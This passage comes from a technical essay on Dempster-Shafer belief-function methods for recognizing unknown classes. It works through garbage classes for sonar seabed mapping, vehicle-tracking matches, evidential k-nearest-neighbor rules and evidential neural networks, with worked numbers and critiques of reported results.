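| Dempster | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
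| Yager | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Smets's model | 33.3 | 21.4 | 27.8 |
| Best other method tested | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Full negation, choosing the most plausible class | 93.3 | 83.3 | 86.1 |

The gap is large, but the comparison gives the older rules masses that exclude classes the classifier wasn't trained on. Anyone who knew each classifier's training classes could add the missing class to its focal sets, and Dempster's rule would then do the same calculation as the new method. The experiment is good evidence that "not trained on" shouldn't be treated as "ruled out", but it doesn't compare the method with flagged sets, which avoid the same mistake. Flagged sets can also leave mass on "none of the listed", whereas the merged list has no place for a fourth species that neither company knows.

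The choice of shared species also helps the method. Versicolor petals are intermediate in size, so classifier A tends to classify a Virginica flower as Versicolor, which correctly excludes Setosa. Classifier B then excludes Versicolor, leaving only Virginica. If the companies had shared Setosa instead, both classifiers would exclude Setosa for the same flower and leave nearly all the mass on {Versicolor, Virginica}. Neither classifier would have learned to tell those two species apart, and combining their masses wouldn't distinguish them.

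## The unlearned seabed: a garbage class and the price of rejection

When the two companies merged their lists of irises, the new list still had no place for a species that neither of them knew. The simplest way to make room for it is to add one element to the frame for everything not listed. Martin and Quidu (2008), in *Decision Support with Belief Functions Theory for Seabed Characterization*, call this element the garbage class. They map the seabed from sonar images, which can show ripples or a shipwreck as well as the rock, sand and silt that the program has learned to recognize.

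Martin and Quidu introduce the element as a way to close an open world, since a list that includes "anything else" is complete. Martin and Osswald (2008), in *Human Experts Fusion for Image Classification*, describe it as a way to open a closed world. Both descriptions are right because the frame is formally complete, so the closed-world rules apply, while the new element covers any unforeseen answer. Martin and Quidu warn that the hard part is deciding how much mass to give this element.

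### Separating novelty from conflict

Suppose that three detectors, one each for rock, sand and silt, examine a patch of seabed and none of them recognizes it. Each puts 0.8 on "not my class" and leaves 0.2 on the whole frame. What happens next depends on whether "not rock" means {sand, silt} or {sand, silt, garbage}:

| Denials that apply | Mass | Result if "not my class" excludes garbage | After rescaling | Result if it includes garbage |
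|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.512 | ∅ | deleted | {garbage} |
| Two (three ways) | 0.128 each | one sediment | 0.262 each | one sediment or garbage |
| One (three ways) | 0.032 each | two sediments | 0.066 each | two sediments or garbage |
| None | 0.008 | frame | 0.016 | frame |

If the denials exclude garbage, no hypothesis is consistent with all three, and a mass of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 goes to the empty set. Dempster's rule removes this mass and rescales the rest, which gives each sediment about 0.262 even though every detector rejected its own sediment. If the denials include garbage, the 0.512 goes to the garbage class and no rescaling is needed. Each sediment then has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2.

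Smets's open-world rule would put the same 0.512 on the empty set, so up to this point the new element has only given that mass a name. Its benefit is that it separates unanimous rejection, which puts mass on garbage, from contradiction between detectors, which puts mass on the empty set. If the rock detector puts 0.8 on {rock} and the sand detector puts 0.8 on {sand}, each with 0.2 on the frame, the product of the two claims, 0.64, goes to the empty set because {rock} and {sand} have no element in common. Neither set contains garbage, so belief in garbage is 0, whether or not the silt detector rejects the patch.

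The flags that Skau and colleagues attached to their focal sets achieve the same separation, and the two methods are algebraically equivalent. "Outside {rock}" corresponds to {sand, silt, garbage}, "in {rock}" corresponds to {rock}, and all the intersections agree. A frame of three hypotheses plus garbage has sixteen subsets, one for each flagged set.

Skau and colleagues nevertheless criticize earlier methods that used such an element as a wildcard. They object that it offers no systematic way to add hypotheses, and that it can't distinguish one missing hypothesis from several unless someone adjusts the masses. The first objection applies only if garbage is treated as indivisible. To add ripple to the list, one can refine the frame by splitting garbage into "ripple" and "anything still unlisted", though the flags make this step unnecessary. The second objection applies equally to the flags,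 since towns and bare rock in the Anchorage image both ended up under "none of the listed". Ripples, shipwrecks and mines would likewise share one label here, although a navy would respond to them differently.

The extra element also has drawbacks when nothing unusual is present. Like any added hypothesis, it doubles the number of subsets. It changes the betting odds too, since with no evidence the pignistic rule gives garbage 1/4 and lowers each sediment from 1/3 to 1/4. For the patch that all three detectors rejected, belief in garbage is 0.512 but its pignistic probability is 0.738, because garbage belongs to all the other focal sets and receives a share of the mass of each.

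### The wildcard in vehicle tracking

Vehicle-tracking engineers were using an element of this kind in the 1990s. A driver-assistance system has to match the objects its sensors perceive now with those already known from a moment ago. Gruyer and Berge-Cherfaoui (1999), in *Matching and decision for Vehicle tracking in road situation*, added a star to the possible matches, meaning "in relation with nothing". A perceived object that matches the star has just appeared, and a known object that matches it has disappeared. Either could also be a false alarm, which the star does not distinguish from a real appearance or disappearance. Royère, Gruyer and Cherfaoui (2000), in *Data association with believe theory*, called this framework the "extended open world". They intended it to indicate both conflict between experts and whether the frame needs a new hypothesis.

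Mercier, Lefèvre and Jolly (2011), in *Object Association with Belief Functions, an application with vehicles*, give a small example. The sensors perceive one object, X, and the system already knows two, Y1 and Y2:

| Comparison | Match | No match | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| X with Y2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

"No match with Y1" means "Y2 or the star". The two denials have only the star in common, so it gets the product of their masses, 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.0675. The two matches contradict each other, so their product, 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, goes to the empty set. The pignistic probabilities are 0.55 for Y2, 0.25 for the star and 0.20 for Y1, so the system matches X with Y2.

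Most of the star's 0.25 comes from shared masses. In another of their examples, all of the star's probability does. X matches Y1 with mass 0.5, and the other 0.5 goes to the frame. X matches Y2 with mass 0.7, and 0.3 counts against that match. No mass goes to the star alone, but "Y1 or the star" gets 0.15, which gives the star a pignistic probability of 0.115.

The star's share also depends on which object is being matched. Y1 can only match X or nothing, so the star's share for Y1 is half of the uncommitted 0.5, or 0.25. For Y2 it is 0.30. The best match is Y2 when we start from X, but Y1 when we start from the known objects. Mercier and colleagues report that such contradictions occurred in less than 1% of the cases in their road data.

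They also let the system refuse to decide, and keep refusal separate from the star. If a wrong match has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of c₀, refusing has the lower expected loss whenever the highest pignistic probability is below 1 − c₀. A tracker can therefore report a new object when the evidence rules out every known one, and refuse when two known objects are equally likely. A seabed program also needs to distinguish sediment of an unknown kind from a patch that could be either sand or silt.

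### Classifiers that compare pairs

In both examples, each source accepts or rejects one hypothesis, so the garbage class can remain possible after a rejection. Martin and Quidu build their seabed program from support vector machines, which learn a boundary between two groups of training examples with the widest possible margin on each side. For three sediments, one can train three "one-versus-rest" classifiers, such as rock against everything else, or three "one-versus-one" classifiers: rock against sand, rock against silt, and sand against silt. They tried both and kept the one-versus-one classifiers. After conversion to belief functions, the one-versus-rest classifiers labeled 70.27% of the sand as silt, compared with 11.91% for the one-versus-one classifiers.

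A support vector machine returns a number f. Its sign gives the side of the boundary, and its size increases with distance from the boundary. For a patch on the rock side of the rock–sand boundary, the masses are

m({rock}) = α · (1 − ½ · e^(−f/λ)),

m({sand}) = α · ½ · e^(−f/λ),

m(Ω) = 1 − α.

Here λ is an average of f over the training data, and α is a discounting factor based on how often the classifier was right on those data. On the boundary, the two sediments get equal mass. Martin and Quidu's printed formula for pairs lacks the factor ½, probably by mistake. Without it, a patch just inside the rock side would have nearly all its mass on sand.

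Each classifier assigns mass only to two single sediments and the whole frame, so combining the classifiers can never put mass on {garbage}. The belief in garbage is therefore 0 for every image, even a picture of a shipwreck. Its plausibility comes only from the mass that all three classifiers leave on the frame.

The conflict mass does not help either. Suppose a patch is obviously rock, and the two classifiers trained on rock each assign 0.9 to it. The sand–silt classifier was not trained on rock, so it has to divide its own 0.9 between sand and silt. If it splits the mass evenly, 0.891 goes to the empty set, even though the patch is a clear case.

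One could instead treat a choice of sand over silt as "not silt", which leaves rock and garbage possible as well as sand. He and colleagues did something similar with the irises. Garbage alone would then get mass only if the classifiers' choices formed a cycle, with rock over sand, sand over silt and silt over rock. If rock won every comparison, {rock, garbage} would remain, so the program could never assign belief to rock alone.

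Giving garbage a fixed mass doesn't work well either. Suppose that every pairwise classifier assigns it 0.1 and leaves nothing on the frame. No sediment appears in all three classifiers, so garbage is the only hypothesis with mass in all three, and Dempster's rule makes it certain for every patch, as in Zadeh's example. If each classifier instead assigns 0.05 to garbage and 0.05 to the frame, the combined belief in garbage is 0.018 for the obvious rock and 0.023 for a patch on which all three pairs are evenly split. Since a fixed mass either determines the result or barely affects it, a useful mass has to vary with the image, for example with its distance from the training images, as in the next case.

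One-versus-rest classifiers allow "not rock" to include garbage, but the "rest" in their training data was sand and silt. A rejection therefore means that the patch looks more like sand or silt than like rock, which is weak evidence that it is something new. The iris detectors, each trained on one species alone, gave a better basis for recognizing something new.

### Training a garbage class

Another option is to train garbage as an ordinary class, which requires examples of things outside the list. Neural network researchers have tried this extensively. Their networks usually end in a softmax, which converts the outputs into probabilities over the known classes. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) considers garbage classes more effective at rejecting unknown inputs than requiring a minimum softmax probability.

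Later tests were less encouraging. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) reports that a garbage class trained on negative samples (images from outside the known classes) was the best approach in "virtually none" of its evaluations. It did worse throughout than the entropic open-set loss, which trains a network to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes for negative samples. A likely reason is that a garbage class forces unrelated images into one region of the network's internal representation. The comparison was not entirely even, because negative samples had more weight in training under the entropic loss. That extra weight also reduced accuracy on known classes when the negatives closely resembled them.

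The more successful method therefore makes an unknown image look like one that could belong to any known class. That works for deciding when to reject, but someone who looks only at the probabilities can't tell whether the image was new or merely unclear.

### Three learned sediments and ripple

Martin and Quidu tested their program on 42 sonar images from a French underwater research group, taken in water 15 to 40 meters deep, on which experts had marked the sediments by hand. They cut the images into tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, about 6.5 meters on each side, and kept 3,500 tiles each of rock (including cobble), sand, silt and ripple. They trained the classifiers on two thirds of the rock, sand and silt tiles, left ripple out of the training, and tested on 1,167 tiles of each kind.

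Ripple is an awkward choice of unknown class. It is a shape that sand or silt can take, so labeling rippled sand as "sand" identifies the material correctly but misses the shape. The classifiers also used six texture measures, such as contrast and uniformity, averaged over four directions. Averaging probably removes much of the striped pattern that a person would use to recognize ripple, leaving an uneven texture like that of rock. When the program had to choose one sediment by pignistic probability, it labeled 56.38% of the ripple as rock and 41.99% as sand.

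Despite their discussion of a garbage class, Martin and Quidu give it no mass in the experiment. They reject tiles with a decision rule from a 1997 remote sensing paper by Le Hégarat-Mascle, Bloch and Vidal-Madjar. The program finds the sediment with the highest belief and accepts it only if

Bel(sediment) ≥ Bel(all the other sediments together).

A tile that fails this test counts as "unlearned". For the tiles that pass, the program chooses the set A with the highest value of

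Pl(A) / |A|^r,

where r is between 0 and 1. At r = 0 the whole frame always wins, and at r = 1 a single sediment wins. At r = 0.6, the setting for the main test, "sand or silt" beats sand if its plausibility is more than about 1.52 times as high. Martin and Quidu found values up to 0.3 too indecisive and values from 0.7 up too decisive.

The results at r = 0.6, in percent of the tiles of each kind, were:

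| True kind | Labeled rock | Labeled sand | Labeled silt | Labeled with several sediments | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 76.69 | 6.26 | 0 | 6.68 | 10.37 |
| Sand | 0.86 | 48.93 | 4.97 | 21.08 | 24.16 |
| Silt | 0.34 | 15.42 | 53.22 | 13.11 | 17.91 |
| Ripple (not learned) | 38.99 | 20.65 | 1.11 | 11.31 | 27.93 |

The printed ripple row also lists 1.71% for "rock, sand or silt", which would bring its total to 101.70%. This entry must be an error, because the others correspond to 455, 241, 13, 113, 19 and 326 tiles, which add up to 1,167.

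The rule rejected 27.93% of the ripple, the unknown class, but it also rejected 24.16% of the sand, which the program had learned. It gave about 61% of the ripple a single wrong label. Ripple was the largest group among the rejected tiles, as Martin and Quidu point out, but it made up only 326 of the 938, or 35%. Rejecting tiles at random would have given 25%. An expert searching the rejected tiles for new kinds of seabed would find familiar sediment in nearly two out of three.

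Without rejection, the program would have labeled 274 of the 326 rejected tiles "rock or sand", 29 "sand or silt", and 23 "sand". So even then, 303 of them would not have been assigned to a single class. None of the 455 ripple tiles labeled as rock were rejected.

The whole frame always has plausibility 1, so at r = 0.6 its score is 1/3^0.6, or about 0.517. A single sediment can win only if its plausibility is at least that high. Unless much of that plausibility comes from mass on the frame, the sediment then has more than half of the belief and passes the rejection test. The test therefore mostly removes tiles that would otherwise have been labelled something like "rock or sand", and keeps the confident mistakes.

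Martin and Quidu also tried the two steps in reverse, choosing a set first and then applying the rejection test only to tiles labeled with several sediments. This can't reject more tiles, because tiles with a single label are now exempt. At r = 0.8 the two orders compare as follows:

| Tiles rejected, % | Rock | Sand | Silt | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection first | 10.37 | 24.16 | 17.91 | 27.93 |
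| Rejection last | 5.06 | 21.51 | 17.31 | 19.62 |

Rejecting last saves about half of the rock tiles that the program would otherwise lose, but the rule then rejects a larger share of sand than of ripple. Martin and Quidu reasonably prefer to reject first for this application.

### Novel or ambiguous?

These numbers raise the question of what the rejection rule detects. With pairwise classifiers, the combined mass function has mass only on single sediments and the whole frame. The belief in "not rock" is therefore m({sand}) + m({silt}), and the program accepts rock when

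m({rock}) ≥ m({sand}) + m({silt}).

The leading sediment needs at least half of the belief assigned to single sediments. This condition compares the known classes with one another but does not measure how much a tile resembles any of them.

Two invented tiles illustrate the problem. Suppose each classifier assigns mass 0.1 to the whole frame. The first tile falls between sand and silt. The two classifiers trained on rock each give rock 0.1 and the other class 0.8, while the sand–silt classifier is evenly split. After combination, sand and silt have belief 0.480 each and rock has 0.030. For the second tile, all three classifiers are evenly split, and each class has belief 0.330. The rule rejects both tiles, although the first is almost certainly sand or silt. Yet a tile of ripple that looks like rock would be accepted as rock with high belief.

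The classifiers can make an unfamiliar tile look ambiguous. The kind that Martin and Quidu use computes f by adding weighted similarities between the new tile and selected training tiles, then subtracting a constant b. For a tile unlike anything in the training data, all the similarities are close to 0, so f is close to −b. If b is small compared with λ, every such tile ends up near the boundary and the rule is likely to reject it. If b is large, the classifier gives the same confident answer for all of them. Whether the rule rejects very unfamiliar tiles thus depends on constants that were chosen in training to separate the known sediments.

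A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence that the rule responds to ambiguity. Martin (2008), in *Belief decision support and reject for textured images characterization*, used 1,000 test tiles of each kind and extended the theory so that a tile could contain more than one sediment. He compared the rejection rule with a closed-world decision, in which the program chose among rock, sand, silt and "at least two of these are present". The rejection rule discarded 100 rock tiles, 230 sand tiles, 190 silt tiles and 269 ripple tiles. The closed-world decision assigned the same number of each kind to "at least two of these are present".

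Martin presents this as an experimental result, but the formulas guarantee it. His version of the pignistic probability counts regions in a diagram of three overlapping circles, one for each sediment. The diagram has seven regions. Each circle covers four, and so does the area where at least two circles overlap. With mass only on single sediments and the frame, the scores are

rock: m({rock}) + ½ · [m({sand}) + m({silt})] + (4/7) · m(Ω),

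at least two: ¾ · [m({rock}) + m({sand}) + m({silt})] + (4/7) · m(Ω).

Rock scores at least as high as "at least two" exactly when m({rock}) ≥ m({sand}) + m({silt}). This is the rejection rule, so the same tiles count as "a sediment we never learned" or "a mixture of sediments we know", depending only on which label the user chose.

Tiles that really do contain two sediments provide a direct test. Both papers used 299 tiles of each of four mixtures. The rule rejected the following numbers:

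| Contents of the tile | Martin and Quidu | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Rock and sand, both learned | 74 | 79 |
| Sand and silt, both learned | 113 | 99 |
| Silt and ripple | 100 | 103 |
| Sand and ripple | 78 | 77 |

In the original experiment, the rule rejected sand with silt most often, at 37.8%, although the program had learned both. It rejected 187 tiles of learned mixtures and 178 tiles of mixtures containing ripple, the unlearned sediment. In the follow-up, the totals were 178 and 180. The rule therefore did not detect the unlearned sediment on mixed tiles.

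Rejection can also discard correct answers. When Martin made the program name the two sediments in each tile, it correctly identified 254 of the 299 tiles of sand and silt. When it could reject tiles first, it correctly identified only 174.

A mixture of known sediments should not go in the garbage class or count as conflict. Martin and Osswald give the example of two experts looking at the same tile, one of whom assigns 0.6 to "rock" and the other 0.5 to "rock and sand". If the frame treats these labels as mutually exclusive, the combination assigns 0.3 to the empty set. If "rock" instead means "rock, with or without sand", the conflict disappears and "rock and sand" gets 0.5. As with diseases that can occur together, the conflict mass can be interpreted only after someone has established what each label excludes.

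Martin and Quidu conclude that their method recognizes the ambiguity between sand and silt well and that ripple "can be partly rejected". They offer the method as support for human experts. The conclusion about sand and silt is sound. The conclusion about ripple is true of the homogeneous tiles, but the rejection there seems to be largely a side effect of ambiguity.

Current work on underwater sound uses stricter tests. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) leaves out each of four ship types in turn and never uses the same recording for training and testing. The seabed test left out only one class. Its description mentions dividing the tiles into training and test sets but not keeping tiles from the same image together, so neighboring tiles may have made the learned sediments easier to recognize.

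The main score in the 2026 paper is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of known inputs that the program accepts and classifies correctly, A, and the share of unknown inputs that it rejects, R:

H = 2AR / (A + R).

A program that never rejects anything scores 0, however well it classifies known inputs. At r = 0.8, the seabed program correctly classified an average of 69.4% of the known tiles and rejected 27.93% of the ripple, which gives H = 0.40. When rejection comes last, the score falls to 0.31.

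A stricter threshold would reject more ripple, but also more of the known sediments. Choosing a good threshold requires examples of unknown classes. Kareinen et al. (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, compared three rejection methods on images of plankton. They recommend a single fixed threshold when images from unknown classes are available to tune it. Separate thresholds for each known class usually improved accuracy, but not significantly. Overall scores were high, but they found that accuracy on the unknown classes still "leaves room for improvement".

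## Images of unknown classes: distance as evidence of ignorance

The sonar program had a garbage class but no good way to assign it mass, because its classifiers only compared the known sediments with one another. A rule that Thierry Denœux published in 1995 uses the distance between an input and the training examples, and assigns less belief as that distance grows.

### Neighbors as evidence

The ordinary k-nearest-neighbor rule finds the k training examples most similar to a new input and takes a majority vote among their classes. Denœux (1995) points out in *A k-Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory* that even the nearest examples may be far from the input. An earlier refinement gives closer neighbors more weight, but it always spreads the weights between 0 and 1, so examples very unlike the input can still decide its class. Denœux considers this a serious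 drawback when some classes may be missing from the training data, as often happens in target recognition and fault diagnosis.

In his rule, each neighbor is a separate piece of evidence. A neighbor of class c at distance d contributes the masses

m({c}) = α · e^(−γd²),

m(Ω) = 1 − α · e^(−γd²).

This is the discounting used for Zadeh's doctors, with a reliability that falls as the distance grows. The constant α is less than 1 because two inputs with identical measurements can belong to different classes, and γ controls how fast the support decreases with distance.

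Denœux's *Application du modèle des croyances transférables en reconnaissance de formes* (1997) derives the exponential from a requirement on discounting. If the measurements are split into two groups, discounting a neighbor for its difference on one group and then for its difference on the other should give the same result as discounting it once for the total distance. The squared distances for the two groups add, while the reliabilities from the two discounts multiply. The exponential of the squared distance meets the requirement because it turns the sum into the product.

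Dempster's rule then pools the k neighbors. Suppose a program knows cats, dogs and horses, with α = 0.9, γ = 1 and k = 3. One new image is close to its neighbors and another is far from them, but both have two cats and a dog as their nearest examples:

| Neighbor | Distance, near image | Mass on its class | Distance, far image | Mass on its class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.3 | 0.823 | 2.0 | 0.016 |
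| Cat | 0.5 | 0.701 | 2.1 | 0.011 |
| Dog | 0.8 | 0.475 | 2.2 | 0.007 |

For the near image, combining the two cats leaves 0.177 × 0.299 = 0.053 on the frame and puts 0.947 on {cat}. The conflict K with the dog is 0.449. After rescaling, {cat} has 0.904, {dog} has 0.046 and the frame has 0.051. For the far image, there is so little conflict that rescaling changes almost nothing. The result is 0.027 on {cat}, 0.007 on {dog} and 0.966 on the frame, which is close to the vacuous mass function, although a majority vote would label this image a cat, as it would the near one.

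The mass on the frame indicates only that the training examples provide little evidence about this image, which might show a horse in an odd pose or a kind of animal absent from the training examples. No one had to add a garbage class or guess how much mass to give it.

The result depends on k. Denœux notes that a very distant example has a negligible influence, and suggests ignoring all but the nearest ones to save work. But many negligible influences add up, because Dempster's rule treats the examples as distinct sources, as it did the repeated jaundice findings. A hundred cats at distance 2, each contributing 0.016, would together give {cat} a belief of 0.81.

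Later versions learn the constants from the training data. *A New Evidential K-Nearest Neighbor Rule based on Contextual Discounting* (Denœux, Kanjanatarakul and Sriboonchitta, 2019) also allows mass on pairs of classes, and it makes a source's reliability depend on the true class of the new input. In the paper's example, a sensor divides its belief equally between "airplane" and "rocket" but is only 60% reliable when the target is an airplane. A report of a rocket might then come from an airplane, so 0.2 of the 0.5 on {rocket} moves to {airplane, rocket}.

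### Ambiguous or far away

A program may refuse an input because the input resembles several known classes about equally (ambiguity rejection) or because it resembles none of them (distance rejection). The sonar program's rule could not separate the two cases, but Denœux's masses do. A third image whose only neighbors are a cat and a dog, both at distance 0.3, gets a mass of 0.451 on each animal and 0.097 on the frame, whereas the far image had 0.966 on the frame.

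Whether the program acts on this difference depends on the decision rule. In the 1997 paper, Denœux sets the cost of a correct label at 0, of a wrong label at 1 and of a refusal at λ₀. If the training set covers every class, the program picks the best class and accepts it only if its score exceeds 1 − λ₀. An optimist uses plausibility as the score, a pessimist uses belief, and a neutral user takes the pignistic probability, which gives the same threshold as the vehicle tracker's. With λ₀ = 0.3 the threshold is 0.7:

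| Score of the best class | Near image | Between cat and dog | Far image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.954, accepted | 0.549, refused | 0.993, accepted as a cat |
| Belief | 0.904, accepted | 0.451, refused | 0.027, refused |
| Pignistic probability | 0.920, accepted | 0.484, refused | 0.349, refused |

The optimistic rule accepts the far image more readily than the near one, because a nearly vacuous mass function makes every class plausible. That is defensible if the list of classes is complete, since the image must then belong to one of the three, but the rule is a bad choice when unknown classes are a concern.

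For an incomplete training set, Denœux adds a garbage class to the frame and one more possible decision, "unknown". Choosing it costs nothing if the class really is unknown and λ₁ if it is not. No neighbor ever supports the new element directly, so its only mass is its share of the frame's. With M known classes, the expected cost of answering "unknown" under the pignistic rule is

λ₁ · (1 − m(Ω)/(M + 1)).

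This is lower than the cost of an ordinary refusal when

m(Ω) > (M + 1) · (1 − λ₀/λ₁).

Denœux uses λ₀ = 0.3 and λ₁ = 0.345. For the three animals, the frame mass then has to exceed 0.52 for an image to be declared unknown. The program labels the near image a cat, rejects the one between cat and dog as ambiguous, and declares the far one unknown. The optimistic rule still labels the far image a cat, and the pessimistic rule never declares an image unknown at these values.

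Denœux tried the rules on two years of daily water measurements from the Seine at Suresnes, upstream of a drinking-water plant. An algorithm had sorted the measurements into four classes of water quality. He judged that the neutral rule matched intuition best. It assigned a class where the data were dense, labelled points far from the data "unknown" and rejected points in between. His evidence consists of maps of these regions, without counts of unknown samples detected or known samples wrongly rejected. *Introduction to the evclass package* (Denœux, 2023), a guide to his software, includes a similar map for iris petals with costs of 0.2 and 0.22, where the frame mass has to exceed 0.36.

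The costs must be set carefully, especially when there are many classes. If λ₁ is no higher than λ₀, the neutral rule never needs an ordinary refusal. If λ₁ is higher than λ₀ · (M + 1)/M, the rule never answers "unknown", even for a vacuous mass function. With λ₀ = 0.3, the usable range for λ₁ runs from 0.3 to 0.4 for three classes but only to 0.3003 for a thousand. The range narrows because the pignistic rule gives the unknown element a single share of the frame mass, however many known classes there are. With many classes, it would be simpler to put a threshold on the frame mass.

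A later variant, *A new belief-based K-nearest neighbor classification method*, makes the distinction in its outputs, with separate results for single classes, sets of classes and rejected inputs.

### A layer on top of an image network

Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left changes most of its pixels. In *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021) therefore use a convolutional neural network to turn each image into a list of learned features. They replace the usual softmax with a layer that measures the distance from these features to a set of prototypes. Each prototype represents many training examples and can belong partly to several classes. The prototypes then contribute masses just as the neighbors did. Training adjusts the features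 and the prototypes together.

A final layer lets the program answer with a set of classes. It is based on a method that Ma and Denœux developed in *Partial classification in the belief function framework*. The user sets the tolerance for imprecision on a scale from 0.5 to 1. With three classes and a tolerance of 0.8, the right class alone scores 1, a pair that contains it scores 0.8, and all three classes together score 0.68.

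The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color images in ten classes. When the program had to name one class, the new layers made little difference:

| Feature network | Accuracy with softmax, % | Accuracy with the evidential layers, % |
|---|---|---|
| NIN | 89.59 | 89.78 |
| FitNet-4 | 93.53 | 93.61 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.21 | 99.08 |

On recordings of ten urban sounds, accuracy rose from 71–72% to around 73%. The layer therefore causes little or no loss of accuracy in ordinary use.

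With its tolerance for imprecision raised to 0.8, the program gave sets of classes for 14% of the CIFAR-10 test images. At 0.9, it did so for 23%. One cat that it had called a dog became "cat or dog", which is an improvement, but a dog that it had labeled correctly also became "cat or dog". A car that it had called an airplane became "cat, deer, dog or horse", so a set can still leave out the correct class.

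Tong and colleagues tested unknown classes with handwritten digits and images from CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, after removing the classes the two share. They counted an image as rejected if the program answered with all ten classes. At tolerances between 0.7 and 0.9, the evidential networks rejected unknown images along with a few known ones, which the softmax networks could not do. Below 0.7 neither kind did well, and at 1 the program answers with all ten classes for every image. Tong and colleagues plot both rejection rates as curves without giving the numbers, so their claim is hard to compare with anyone else's. They report that the program rejected more of the digits than of the CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training data.

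The answer "all ten classes" also merges the two kinds of rejection. In the three-class example, an image with a third of its mass on each class gets the full list, and so may an image with all its mass on the frame. The outcome for the second image depends on a pessimism index between 0 and 1, which is the weight given to the worst case. A single class is then worth 1 minus the index and the full list is worth 0.68, so the program gives the full list only if the index is above 0.32. Tong and colleagues choose the index that works best on the training set, where every image belongs to a known class, so the choice doesn't reward rejecting images of unknown classes. Novelty and ambiguity can be told apart by reading the frame mass before the last layer converts it into a decision.

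Tong (2022), in *Evidential deep neural network in the framework of Dempster-Shafer theory*, adds an explicit "anything else" class when combining networks that learned different lists of classes, similar to the garbage class used for the seabed.

### Scoring the unknown class directly

OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced in 2016, computes a score for "unknown" from distances. For each known class, it averages the network's final activations over the correctly classified training images and records how far each of those images lies from the average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest of these distances. For a new image, the fitted distribution gives a number between 0 and 1 that measures how extreme the image's distance from the class average is. OpenMax subtracts a corresponding part of the highest class scores,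 adds the amount removed to a new "unknown" score, and converts all the scores to probabilities. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

A single threshold treats an image just above it and one just below it as opposites. The evidential version of 2024, by Yang, Han and colleagues, in *A Dual-threshold Based Evidential Openmax Approach for Open Set Recognition*, replaces it with two, ε₁ = ε + 0.1 and ε₂ = ε − 0.1. The frame contains only "known" and "unknown", and each network contributes

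m({known}) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − ε₁))),

m({unknown}) = 1 / (1 + e^(10(p − ε₂))),

with the rest on the frame. If ε is 0.5, an image with p = 0.5 gets 0.27 on each side and 0.46 on the frame, while one with p = 0.9 gets 0.95 on "known". Five networks of different designs each produce such a mass function, Dempster's rule combines them, and the program rejects the image if "unknown" has the higher pignistic probability.

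With one network, the two thresholds don't change the decision. The formulas are symmetric around ε, so "known" beats "unknown" exactly when p is above ε, as in plain OpenMax. Any benefit must come from combining the networks, but the combination has the same weakness as in Zadeh's example of the doctors. When "unknown" wins outright in one network, that network puts mass 1 on {unknown}. The other four can never put mass 1 on {known}, so Dempster's rule makes "unknown" certain even if all four put high mass on {known}. Discounting each network slightly would prevent this.

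Yang and colleagues trained the networks on four CIFAR-10 classes. The unknown images came from the rest of CIFAR-10, or from 10 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. They report accuracy over known and unknown images together, and the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one (50% is guessing). Plain OpenMax used one network, and a further comparison simply averaged the outputs of all five:

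| Method | Accuracy / AUROC, rest of CIFAR-10 | 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 50 classes of CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain OpenMax, one network | 66.6 / 68.8 | 72.2 / 80.7 | 70.7 / 79.9 |
| Average of five networks | 70.7 / 75.3 | 76.0 / 86.2 | 74.3 / 84.5 |
| Evidential combination of five | 72.2 / 78.8 | 77.4 / 87.3 | 75.6 / 85.1 |

The evidential method scores best in every column, but about three quarters of its gain in accuracy comes from using five networks instead of one. Its lead over averaging is about 1.5 percentage points, less than the reported spread of 2.6 to 3.1 across five runs. The accuracies also assume the best possible threshold, which a user who has never seen the unknown classes could not count on finding.

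None of these figures shows separately how many unknown images the program caught and how many known images it wrongly refused. The paper also reports OSCR, which counts a known image only if the program both accepts it and names its class correctly. OSCR should therefore be no higher than AUROC when both use the same confidence score, but for plain OpenMax on CIFAR-10, OSCR is 84.0 and AUROC is 68.8. Either the two measures use different confidence scores or one of the figures is wrong.

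### Evidential networks in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent tests of "evidential" networks concern a different design, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes the two designs separately. In the more common one, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the class probabilities. The uncertainty, or vacuity, is the number of classes divided by the sum of that number and the total evidence. With ten classes, it is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the total evidence is 90. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes using vacuity as a warning signal, since a high value should mean that the network has little evidence. Vacuity corresponds to the frame mass in Denœux's rule, but the network learns to produce the evidence directly and doesn't measure distance to any training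 example, so the evidence won't necessarily fall when an image is unlike the training data.

The results are mixed. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) tested networks trained on only five examples of each CIFAR-100 class, with photographs of house numbers as the unknown images. A new training penalty raised the AUROC from 0.633 to 0.882, but the images were scored by their highest class probability, so the gain does not show that vacuity, the uncertainty mass, improved. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) tested both scores, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown. Its method beat the best earlier one by 8.89% using vacuity and by 5.01% using the highest class probability.

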